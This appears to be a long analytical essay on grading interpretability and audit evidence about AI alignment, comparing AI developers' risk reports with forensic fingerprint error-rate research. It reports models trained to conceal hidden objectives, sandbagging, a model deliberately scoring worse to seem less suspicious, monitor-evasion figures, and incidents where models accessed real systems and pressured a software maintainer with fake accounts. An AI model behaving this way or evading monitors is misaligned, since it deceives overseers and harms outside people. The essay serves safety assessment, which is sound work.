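Selection is less safe than the example suggests if the ideas tend to succeed or fail together, as one reader of the essay objected. In the extreme case, either all the ideas work or none do, and a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way. A pass on the first attempt would still mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass on the second would mean 10%, and on the third about 1%. An overseer therefore needs to know how many models failed before this one passed.

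*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that the line between training and testing is less clear than this, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. It is better to train on some proxies and hold others back for testing. In a safety case, the developer should at least say which measures it held back.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how far concealment spreads beyond the questions a model was trained to resist. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the hidden-objective model and trained it not to confess. It then also resisted questioning techniques that its training hadn't included. One of these asks the model to complete a third-person description of its own strange behaviour. This technique revealed something in 11.4% of samples in the original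 experiment but almost never worked on the new model.

Yet one autoencoder feature still activated when the model exploited a reward flaw, so training the outputs had not removed the internal trace. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an audit and are unsure whether a team would have found the feature useful, especially since it also responds to chemistry. In *AuditBench*, concealment training did make internal tools less effective. On models with the stronger version of that training, giving the agent one of these tools lowered its success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

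The share of hidden failures that auditors catch matters when developers compare audits of successive models. If auditors catch a share *p* of all hidden failures and find *X*, the true number is about *X* / *p*. Finding seven failures suggests 10 in total if *p* is 70% and 100 if *p* is 7%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that if detection gets worse with scale, as it might for behaviour selected to evade audits, audit results can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

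### Grounds for alarm but not for reassurance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found the field of interpretability, used to share the hope that it would make safeguards highly reliable. But he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of that hope is probably dead.

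Nanda accepts the usual argument for interpretability, which is that a deceptive model can produce the outputs its developers want, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. But he thinks people who distrust behavioural tests for this reason should be as strict about internal ones. Models spread concepts across many neurons, autoencoders make errors, and researchers have no ground truth about what a model is really doing. A model may also contain many messy special cases that a tidy explanation misses. It is therefore very hard to prove that something is absent from a model. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to show this is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

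Error rates can produce this asymmetry. Suppose a method finds 20% of harmful objectives but falsely flags only 1% of sound models. A flag would raise the overseer's estimate from 10% to 69%, while a clean result would lower it to 8.2%.

Different error rates would reverse this result. If auditors caught 95% of harmful objectives and wrongly flagged 20% of sound models, a clean result could reduce the chance of a harmful objective to 0.7%, but an alarm would raise it only to 35%. Internal evidence can therefore reassure an overseer in principle. But it is hard to show that auditors would catch 95% of the objectives nobody planted, because there is no known answer to check their findings against.

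Perhaps auditors don't need to find every mechanism. If a model deceived its developers as a general policy, there should be traces in many places, and the auditors would only have to tell whether the overall level of deception was high or low. That would be much easier than explaining the whole model, but it wouldn't help with a model that was honest except on one input in 1,000.

Nanda would still give clean results some weight. Proving absence is just as hard with behavioural tests, and he would combine imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. On that view, the auditors' −5 decibans are useful evidence, provided the overseer doesn't count them as −20.

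### Whether anyone would act on an alarm

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes a hypothetical tool that reads a model's internals and warns that a proposed action would have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be an accident. Even after an explanation, nobody can see how the action would cause them. Redwood Research doubts that such a warning would persuade the relevant people to do anything drastic, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. These people would want to see the model do something wrong that they could understand.

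Their reluctance could be reasonable. An overseer who thinks the auditors' false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50% should raise their estimate of the chance of a harmful objective to 22% after an alarm, not to the 61% that would be right if the rate were known to be 5%. The auditors in the sandbagging game faced a similar problem. Their probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms and were hard to interpret and calibrate, so the team struggled to trust them.

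Redwood Research still sees uses for internal evidence, above all in helping auditors find bad behaviour that they can show to others. In one example from *AuditBench*, the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. When an autoencoder showed it features related to regulation and governance, it questioned the model about AI policy until the bias came out, succeeding in 8 runs. Two tools that didn't use the model's internals succeeded in 15. Auditors have to limit such searches, because with enough effort they might find an input that makes any model look misaligned.

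Internal evidence might also help determine what a model's bad behaviour means, such as whether it sabotaged research deliberately. If employees believe an alarm, they can take precautions that require little effort without convincing anyone else.

One reader of the essay took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain a suspicious probe result clearly enough for decision-makers to see why it is alarming. Clearer explanations would help, but the sceptical overseer's 22% reflects uncertainty about how often the probe raises false alarms, which researchers can address by running it on many sound models and publishing the results.

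Redwood Research also suggests relying on commitments made in advance, perhaps a legally binding contract that takes effect when a detector raises an alarm. The developer and the overseer would have to agree on the trigger and the consequence before either knew the result. Such a rule is pass-fail, but it governs the decision rather than the explanation, and the two parties could use graded evidence to set it. Given a 61% chance of a harmful objective after an alarm, they might agree to delay the release while the auditors looked for behaviour that other people could observe directly.

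## How AI developers and reviewers have weighed explanations so far

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of risk reports that show how it weighs evidence from inside its models. The reports contain many grades, but hardly any are for explanations.

### From thresholds to verbal grades

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. They judged the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted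 drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out.

Anthropic began requiring such reports regularly in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of part of a later Anthropic document, describes the new policy as focusing less on whether a model is above or below a capability threshold and more on overall risk. This is a move from pass-fail judgements towards graded ones.

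Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, grades four risks separately. It rates the risk of sabotage by a model as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same grade to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and help with novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The last grade is the most informative because it separates the size of the risk from how sure Anthropic is about it.

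In the report's section on sabotage, "exploratory interpretability investigations" are one of seven kinds of evidence for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and audits that look for dangerous goals. Interpretability therefore supports the secondary claim that the assessment is trustworthy, while the claim that the model has no dangerous goals rests on the assessment itself.

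METR also reviewed two versions of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

### Eleven moderate factors and ten weak ones

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it had released only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) starts from the observation that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic therefore assessed alignment, which affects the chance of an attempt, separately from monitoring and security, which affect the chance of success. It then considered six ways in which things could go wrong and rated the factors that make each one less likely:

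| What the model might do | Moderate factors | Weak factors |
|---|---|---|
| Do poor work throughout safety research | Unlikely to try; staff check its work | Monitoring; training that rewards good work on similar tasks |
| Sabotage a few important safety projects | Unlikely to try; monitoring | Staff check its work |
| Plant backdoors in code | Unlikely to try; monitoring; other security | None |
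| Poison a successor's training data | Unlikely to try | Data review and monitoring; better safeguards in future |
| Copy itself to an outside server | Unlikely to try; limited harm if it succeeds | Monitoring; security around the model's weights |
| Run unmonitored inside Anthropic | Unlikely to use such access harmfully | Unlikely to try; monitoring; checks on computer use |

None of the 21 factors is strong, yet Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". That could be right, since several moderate obstacles can together form a strong one if they fail for different reasons. But Anthropic gives no rule for combining the factors and no probability for "moderate" or "very low", so an outsider cannot check whether the conclusion follows from the factors.

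The two halves of the assessment are also not independent, because both rely on tests of whether Mythos Preview can act covertly. If it can't, the alignment assessment would probably have exposed any misalignment, and the monitors would probably catch any misbehavior later. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, it could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation.

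Anthropic calls this moderately strong evidence but acknowledges its limits. The prompts contain the secret, which may be harder to keep than a goal hidden inside the model. Anthropic also can't rule out sandbagging on the side-task tests. In one transcript from a separate evaluation, the model deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

A made-up example shows why the shared evidence matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harmful attempt and a 10% chance that it would succeed, so the risk is 0.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests badly underestimate the model's covert abilities. If they do, the chances are really 20% and 60%, and the risk is 12%. The overall risk is then about 1.7%, more than three times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong.

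The update also shows why an overseer shouldn't treat a grade for alignment as a grade for safety. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

### What the internal evidence contributed

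The April update uses internal evidence mainly to address a familiar worry that a model may recognise behavioural tests and behave better than usual during them. Anthropic's researchers found representations inside Mythos Preview that were related to awareness of being tested, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have worsened.

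The model became slightly worse in some respects, cooperating more often with harmful instructions and misuse, but the researchers saw only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic treats this as "some evidence" that the model wasn't hiding worse behaviour. It admits that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such behaviour, and its researchers did not use the method in their most realistic tests. The main safeguard against test awareness was data from Anthropic's own staff using the model for real work.

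Elsewhere, Anthropic says that limited interpretability work on recent models adds to its reassurance about them. Only one of the 21 factors explicitly mentions interpretability, and Anthropic rates it weak. That factor concerns future work. Anthropic expects better methods for comparing two models' internals, and for tracing behaviour back to training data, to make it harder for Mythos Preview to poison a successor undetected.

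Anthropic reported in the system card, the document it publishes with each new model, that early versions of Mythos Preview had sometimes taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outsider's summary of the card, reports that internal features associated with avoiding suspicion were active even when the model's written reasoning left its intentions ambiguous. The researchers also found that directions in the activations linked to calm, positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive behaviour. Directions linked to frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

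These results come from interventions as well as correlations, so they are relatively strong evidence about the behaviour in question. But Anthropic had found that behaviour through audits, users' reports and monitoring, and the internal work helped to explain it. Redwood Research recommends using internal evidence in much the same way, to help people understand bad behaviour that they can also observe. The internal work is much weaker evidence that no other bad behaviour remains.

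### The audit that missed a planted flaw

Anthropic has tested its audits on models that it deliberately made misaligned. In the latest exercise before the April update, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, which the researchers had chosen because it would be hard for auditors to detect, though they had not trained the model to conceal it in other situations.

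Anthropic reports that its auditing had caught misaligned models in all its earlier exercises. That summary is a kind of pass-fail verdict, and the results behind it were more mixed. In one exercise, an automated audit found odd behaviours in seven of ten models. One of the three it missed was a passive form of research sandbagging, which is among the dangers that the April update is supposed to rule out. In another exercise, four models trained to be subtly misaligned all scored worse than the models they were compared with, and a short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four. But the reviewers also found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models. Anthropic had worked extensively to make the flaw difficult to find in only one of these earlier exercises, in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective.

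Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its existing view that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. It adds that its ordinary use of Mythos Preview wouldn't trigger this behaviour, and that its monitors caught both the behaviour and the data used to train it. These points are reasonable, but Anthropic also says that the triggering conditions are plausible in real use, so a new tool with a shared memory file could have made a harmless flaw harmful.

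The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion in *Claude Mythos*, arguing that the exercise confirms that fairly simple strategies could get a misaligned model through every test if training happened to produce them and nobody noticed. He is still confident that Anthropic judged this model's alignment correctly.

The evidence about monitoring is much easier to weigh because Anthropic reports how often its monitors raise an alarm. These figures are for one of its main monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts of other models' work:

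| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview had completed in a test of covert work | 93% |
| Hard benchmark cases | 87% |
| The same cases, surrounded by long stretches of harmless text | 32% |
| The best attack strategy found by an outside tester | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal use | 1% |

The outside tester was a METR employee who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Grading the monitor "high" would hide the table's most important fact, that the monitor works well only against those who don't know how to beat it. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview doesn't know how and can't practise, and admits to relying heavily on this ignorance. Anthropic also notes that the 32% is less representative of real use, since the monitor normally checks a long transcript many times.

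An overseer could put these figures directly into a calculation like those for audits. No comparable figures exist for the internal evidence. Anthropic could get them by suppressing test awareness in models that researchers have trained to behave well only during tests, and counting how often they then behave badly.

### Redwood Research's objection

In August 2026 Redwood Research challenged the central inference in the Mythos Preview update. Anthropic had argued that if the model were coherently misaligned, meaning it consistently pursued bad goals in most situations, the assessment would probably have detected it. Redwood regards such assessments as weak evidence. It doesn't think this weakness is critical yet, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before any assessment.

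Anthropic considers three explanations for a clean test result: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has them and hid them, or it has them but the tests never triggered them. Anthropic thinks the first is significantly more likely than the other two together. Based on tests of the model's ability to act covertly, it is moderately confident that the model couldn't have hidden such tendencies. It accepts some remaining risk that the tests never triggered them, as happened in the exercise with the memory file.

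Both organisations could therefore support the release while disagreeing about how much the audit contributed, which the phrase "very low" doesn't show. An overseer might arrive at a 1% chance that the model is unsafe by starting at 2% and seeing a result twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, or by starting at 20% and seeing a result about 25 times as likely. In the first case the audit hardly matters, and a more capable model that began under more suspicion would need a much better audit. Anthropic reports its final confidence but not how much the assessment changed it, which is the point in dispute.

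Verbal grades can also be dropped when a conclusion is quoted. The opening sentence of Redwood's essay quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", but omits the words "with moderate confidence", which come before it in the April update. Someone who read only that sentence would think the conclusion was unqualified.

Later events gave another reason to be careful with results that show no problems. In April, Anthropic had drawn some reassurance from the lack of warning signs in its earlier models. That summer it found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one incident dated from January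 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The incidents show that a record without warning signs is only as reliable as the search for those signs. Anthropic had acknowledged in April that its main monitoring system did not cover most tests. The incidents don't show that the models had hidden goals, since the testers had told the models they were in a simulation.

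### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on the model's failure in capability tests, so it doesn't depend on what goals the model has. If the model can't scheme effectively, a bad goal would have little effect, and an overseer doesn't need an explanation of the model's internals.

DeepMind argued for a claim of inability, which is either true or false. Its outside reviewers graded how well each claim was supported, so they could accept the test results and still judge the claim about deployment to be weakly supported.

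Arguments from inability also stop holding as models improve. Anthropic uses one as part of its case, and the rise from roughly zero to 3.8% on SHADE-Arena already weakened it a little. Explanations would become more valuable if developers could no longer rely on models being bad at deception. But clean results from behavioural tests would then also be weaker evidence, and developers would have to rely much more on the tests of realism that now depend on internal evidence.

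### Higher grades and closer reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims and puts a verbal grade in the wording of most of them. One is that severe misalignment which nobody knows about, and which affects most of a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
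- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of the current models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Four modest grades combine into a stronger one, as they should when the support is diverse. But the lines of argument are not fully independent, because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment are both reassuring only if the models involved couldn't have hidden their misalignment. The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that the model has only a weak ability to act covertly, and the first limitation it lists is that it may have underestimated this ability. Interpretability had its own heading in this argument in February but no longer does.

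In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that two of the four ratings went up but neither rose above "low". Anthropic thought the evidence on misalignment could still plausibly support "very low". Without a definition of the ratings, an overseer with a cut-off for release could not tell how much probability separates "very low" from "low".

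Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review should count for less than an outside one, given how AI judges treat models from their own family. The outside reviewers had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

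METR had much better access when it examined the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

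The reviewers accepted the grade of "low" but doubted that the models were still below a pass-fail threshold. The threshold gave them a definite claim to dispute, which the grade did not. But an overseer who heard only about the threshold might have thought METR considered the models much more dangerous than it did.

### When the model supplies the explanation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to weigh another kind of explanation after its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes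 the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

In its written reasoning, the model gave the excuse that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this excuse by recreating the situation. The model often gave the same excuse and supported it with invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

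The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real. A model's stated reasons do not explain its internals, but here the investigators could check them against its behaviour. Without that check, those reasons might have served as a defeater, grounds for discounting the evidence against the model.

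UK AISI's broader research on sabotage is easier to use because it reports rates. Its researchers started models partway through AI research that already contained acts of sabotage, and counted how often the models continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's April update had reported a similar result from an outside partner only as "more than twice as likely". From that ratio alone, an overseer could not tell whether Mythos Preview continued the sabotage rarely or in most cases.

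### Verdict, grade or neither

| Document | Conclusion about risk or support | Treatment of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A verbal grade for each risk | Listed as "exploratory" support for the reliability of the alignment assessment |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | "Some evidence" from suppressing test awareness; one weak factor based on future methods |
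| DeepMind's external reviewers, April 2026 | Moderate support for a narrow claim, weak support for a broad one | Neither, because the evidence was behavioural |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Low" for misalignment, with grades on supporting claims | No separate heading in the misalignment argument |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, October 2026 | Behaviour is important evidence of misalignment | The model's own reasons rejected as invalid |

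None of these documents contains a pass mark for explanations of a model's internals. The closest they come to a grade is a phrase such as "some evidence", which describes a method's result but doesn't include an estimate of how often the method would miss a problem.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks setting a standard now would be premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. People would first need a shared understanding of the current risk and of how well existing safeguards work. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort confirming safety claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

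An overseer who can see which features the auditors examined, on which prompts and with what controls, can disagree with the grade and work out a different one. Other scientists could also judge whether the auditors had done a good job, which is almost impossible if the auditors publish only a conclusion. Companies will want to protect commercial secrets, which limits how much auditors can disclose. Cotra offers METR's own report on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as an example of this openness, but that report described its methods and withheld the prompts and the code.

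## What forensic science learned from categorical conclusions

For most of the twentieth century, fingerprint examiners told courts that a print either was or wasn't the defendant's, rather than grading the strength of the evidence. When critics asked how often these conclusions were wrong, nobody had measured the error rate on a large scale.

### How examiners came to report verdicts

A latent print is a mark someone leaves unintentionally, for example on a door handle. It is often small, smudged or distorted. An examiner first decides whether it is good enough to use, then compares it with an exemplar, a clearer print from a known person. The examiner reports an identification (the same finger made both), an exclusion (different fingers did) or an inconclusive result. A second examiner normally checks identifications.

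The amount of agreement needed for a fingerprint identification varies. Polish examiners require at least 10 to 12 matching details, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, while American examiners rely on their own expertise. The profession also resisted graded conclusions. From 1979 to 2010, the International Association for Identification, the examiners' main professional body, barred its members from testifying that an identification was merely possible, probable or likely. Firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, use similar categories but divide inconclusive results into three.

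In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, and an FBI committee called for research on how accurate examiners were. Congress also requested a review of forensic science from the National Research Council. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the resulting report, found that hardly anyone had rigorously tested the basic premises of many forensic methods. It also rejected claims that fingerprint comparison had an error rate of zero, because prints from different fingers can be similar enough to confuse even if no two fingers are alike.

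In PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), President Obama's science advisers wanted evidence from studies in which examiners judge samples of known origin. They accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but thought its error rate would surprise many jurors, since false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed. The advisers also called its standard circular, because examiners could declare a common origin when two sets of marks were in "sufficient agreement", and agreement was sufficient when the examiner thought a different origin practically impossible.

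The main complaint in both reports was that examiners gave verdicts without knowing how often they were wrong. More cautious wording would not have fixed that.

### What happened when researchers tested the examiners

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large test, run by the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The same finger had made both prints in 520 of the pairs, and the other 224 came from different fingers. The researchers made those 224 pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million people for similar prints.

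The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once. Ulery and colleagues attribute some of the difference to a professional culture that treats a false identification as the worse error.

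No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six false identifications. Examiners more often made the same false exclusion. If all the pairs had been equally hard, the chance of two examiners both wrongly excluding a pair would have been 7.5% squared, or about 0.56%. Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher chance, 0.85%, because some pairs led many examiners to the same mistake.

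The FBI has since replaced its database with a bigger and better one, which can produce more convincing lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, therefore ran a new test with 156 examiners. Each received 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, and To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that the examiners weren't told these proportions. The last column below is the likelihood ratio that follows from the results:

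| Examiner's report | Same finger | Different fingers | How far the report favours one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | About 310 to 1 for the same finger |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | About 17 to 1 for different fingers |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | About 1.4 to 1 for the same finger |
| Latent print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% | About 1.1 to 1 for different fingers |

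The researchers found no sign that the new database had made false identifications more common. One participant made most of them, so that person's error rate was far higher than the 0.2%, and nearly everyone else's was lower.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a similar test, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons. The estimated rate of false identifications was 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. About four in five examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions.

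Courts may still be trusting such figures too much. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023), these studies don't sample examiners properly and don't account for large numbers of missing responses. Most of the examiners Ulery and colleagues tested were volunteers, and all of them knew they were taking a test.

### Leaving the verdict to the court

The Interpol review cites an argument by Biedermann and colleagues that an identification is a decision. It depends on the prints, but also on how likely the person was to be the source before anyone compared the prints and on how bad each possible mistake would be. An examiner who declares an identification is therefore doing part of the court's job.

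Alternatively, the examiner can report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. The court supplies the prior probability from the rest of the evidence. If that evidence makes it 50% likely that the defendant left the print, a likelihood ratio of 310 raises the probability to 99.7%. If the defendant is one of 1,000 people equally likely to have left it, the same ratio raises the probability to only about 24%, yet the word "identification" would sound equally conclusive in both trials.

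The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes adopted this approach in its guideline for evaluative reporting, ENFSI (2015). Examiners first assign a number and can then translate it into words. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give a scale based on the guideline:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
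| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

On this scale, the average fingerprint identification in the 2025 results gives "moderately strong" support, though the support would vary with the clarity of the print. The clean audit that lowered an overseer's estimate from 10% to 3.4% had a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the model being sound, which is only "weak" support.

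Laboratories have adopted likelihood ratios unevenly. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used them in all its departments since 2010, and that the European network, ENFSI, wanted nearly sixty laboratories to do the same. ENFSI warned that this was "unlikely to occur overnight", and it is hard to tell how many have done so. *Cartridge case and bullet comparison* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues) describes three European institutes that report firearms evidence this way. *An introductory guide to evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Catoggio, Bunford and colleagues) found the approach common for DNA in Australia and New Zealand, but less so for fingerprints and other patterns. The American examiners in the 2025 results still used the traditional categories.

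ISO 21043-4, an international standard published in June 2025, also sets requirements for how examiners in every forensic discipline interpret what they observe, whether they rely on judgement or a statistical model (ISO, 2025). But according to *Animal Species and Identity Testing*, a review from that December, no accreditation body was yet assessing laboratories against it.

### Whether an inconclusive result is an error

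Anyone who reports an error rate for a three-way verdict has to decide what to do with the inconclusive results. The choice can matter more than the examiners' skill. Here are four ways of calculating error rates from the 2025 results, leaving out unusable prints:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Error rate, different fingers | Error rate, same finger |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but included in the total | 0.2% | 5.0% |
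| Left out altogether | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Counted as exclusions | 0.2% | 25.7% |
| Counted as errors | 15.8% | 25.7% |

When the prints came from different fingers, there were 0.2 false identifications and 12.9 inconclusive results for every 82.9 usable comparisons. Counting both as errors gives an error rate of 13.1 / 82.9, or 15.8%.

PCAST left inconclusive results out of its error rates. Dror and Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive result as an error if a panel of experts, or most examiners, judged that the prints contained enough information for a conclusion. Otherwise examiners could avoid errors in a test by calling every hard comparison inconclusive. Their opponents reply that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result makes no claim about who left the print, so the result can't be false. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive result to a toxicology result below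 the test's detection limit, where the laboratory can't tell whether a substance is present.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight papers on the dispute and concludes that people have expected too much of error rates. It gives the example of a method that always returns "inconclusive", which would be useless even though it would never make a false identification or a false exclusion.

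In a more realistic example from Swofford and colleagues, two methods each have 1% false identifications and 1% false exclusions. With the first method, inconclusive results are four times as common for different sources as for the same source, and with the second, the ratio is reversed. An inconclusive result is therefore evidence in the suspect's favour under the first method and against the suspect under the second, and the likelihood ratios differ by a factor of 16. Error rates alone cannot show this, so Swofford and colleagues want laboratories to publish how often each conclusion occurs for each kind of sample.

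Tests of firearms examiners show a similar problem. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners had almost the same error rates for two models of pistol, but they correctly matched cartridge cases from one model 12 percentage points less often because they were more often unsure.

Swofford and colleagues still think an inconclusive result can be a different kind of mistake, a failure to follow the laboratory's written procedure. An examiner makes this mistake by reporting "inconclusive" when a comparison meets the procedure's criteria for an identification. An examiner who declares an identification without meeting the criteria has also acted inappropriately, even if the identification is correct. The published error rates describe what happens when people follow the method, so they don't apply to an examiner who departs from it.

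AI auditors who are allowed to answer "can't tell" could run into the same dispute. They should report how often they give that answer for flawed models and for sound ones. If that answer is much more common for flawed models, an overseer should treat it as a warning.

### Would more categories help?

The three categories hide a lot of disagreement. In the 2011 test, 23% of decisions on same-finger pairs were not identifications, even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the pair. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between examiners to their individual, unstated thresholds, and find that the three-level scale doesn't precisely represent what examiners conclude. These thresholds also affect how much evidence a verdict provides. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* estimates that an identification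 has a likelihood ratio of about 500, and that a small shift in the examiner's threshold can halve it.

A scale with more categories recovers some of the lost information. The examiners in the 2011 test could also mark an inconclusive comparison as having corresponding features. They did so in 6.2% of comparisons with usable prints, and 80.6% of those pairs came from the same finger. But about 60% of all comparisons with usable prints involved the same finger, so the extra category had a likelihood ratio of only about 3. That could give detectives a useful lead, but it would be weak evidence in court, and a jury might easily take "corresponding features" to mean something much stronger.

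Adding categories doesn't ensure that their names match the strength of the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, a 2026 analysis, found that when examiners comparing faces chose "strong support", the likelihood ratio was about 27, which is moderate on the scale based on the ENFSI guideline. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, reached a similar conclusion about the wording that firearms examiners use. In both cases, researchers could discover the exaggeration only because they knew the right answers. Anthropic's "moderate" and "weak" factors have never been tested against known answers.

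### When weak support counts against a claim

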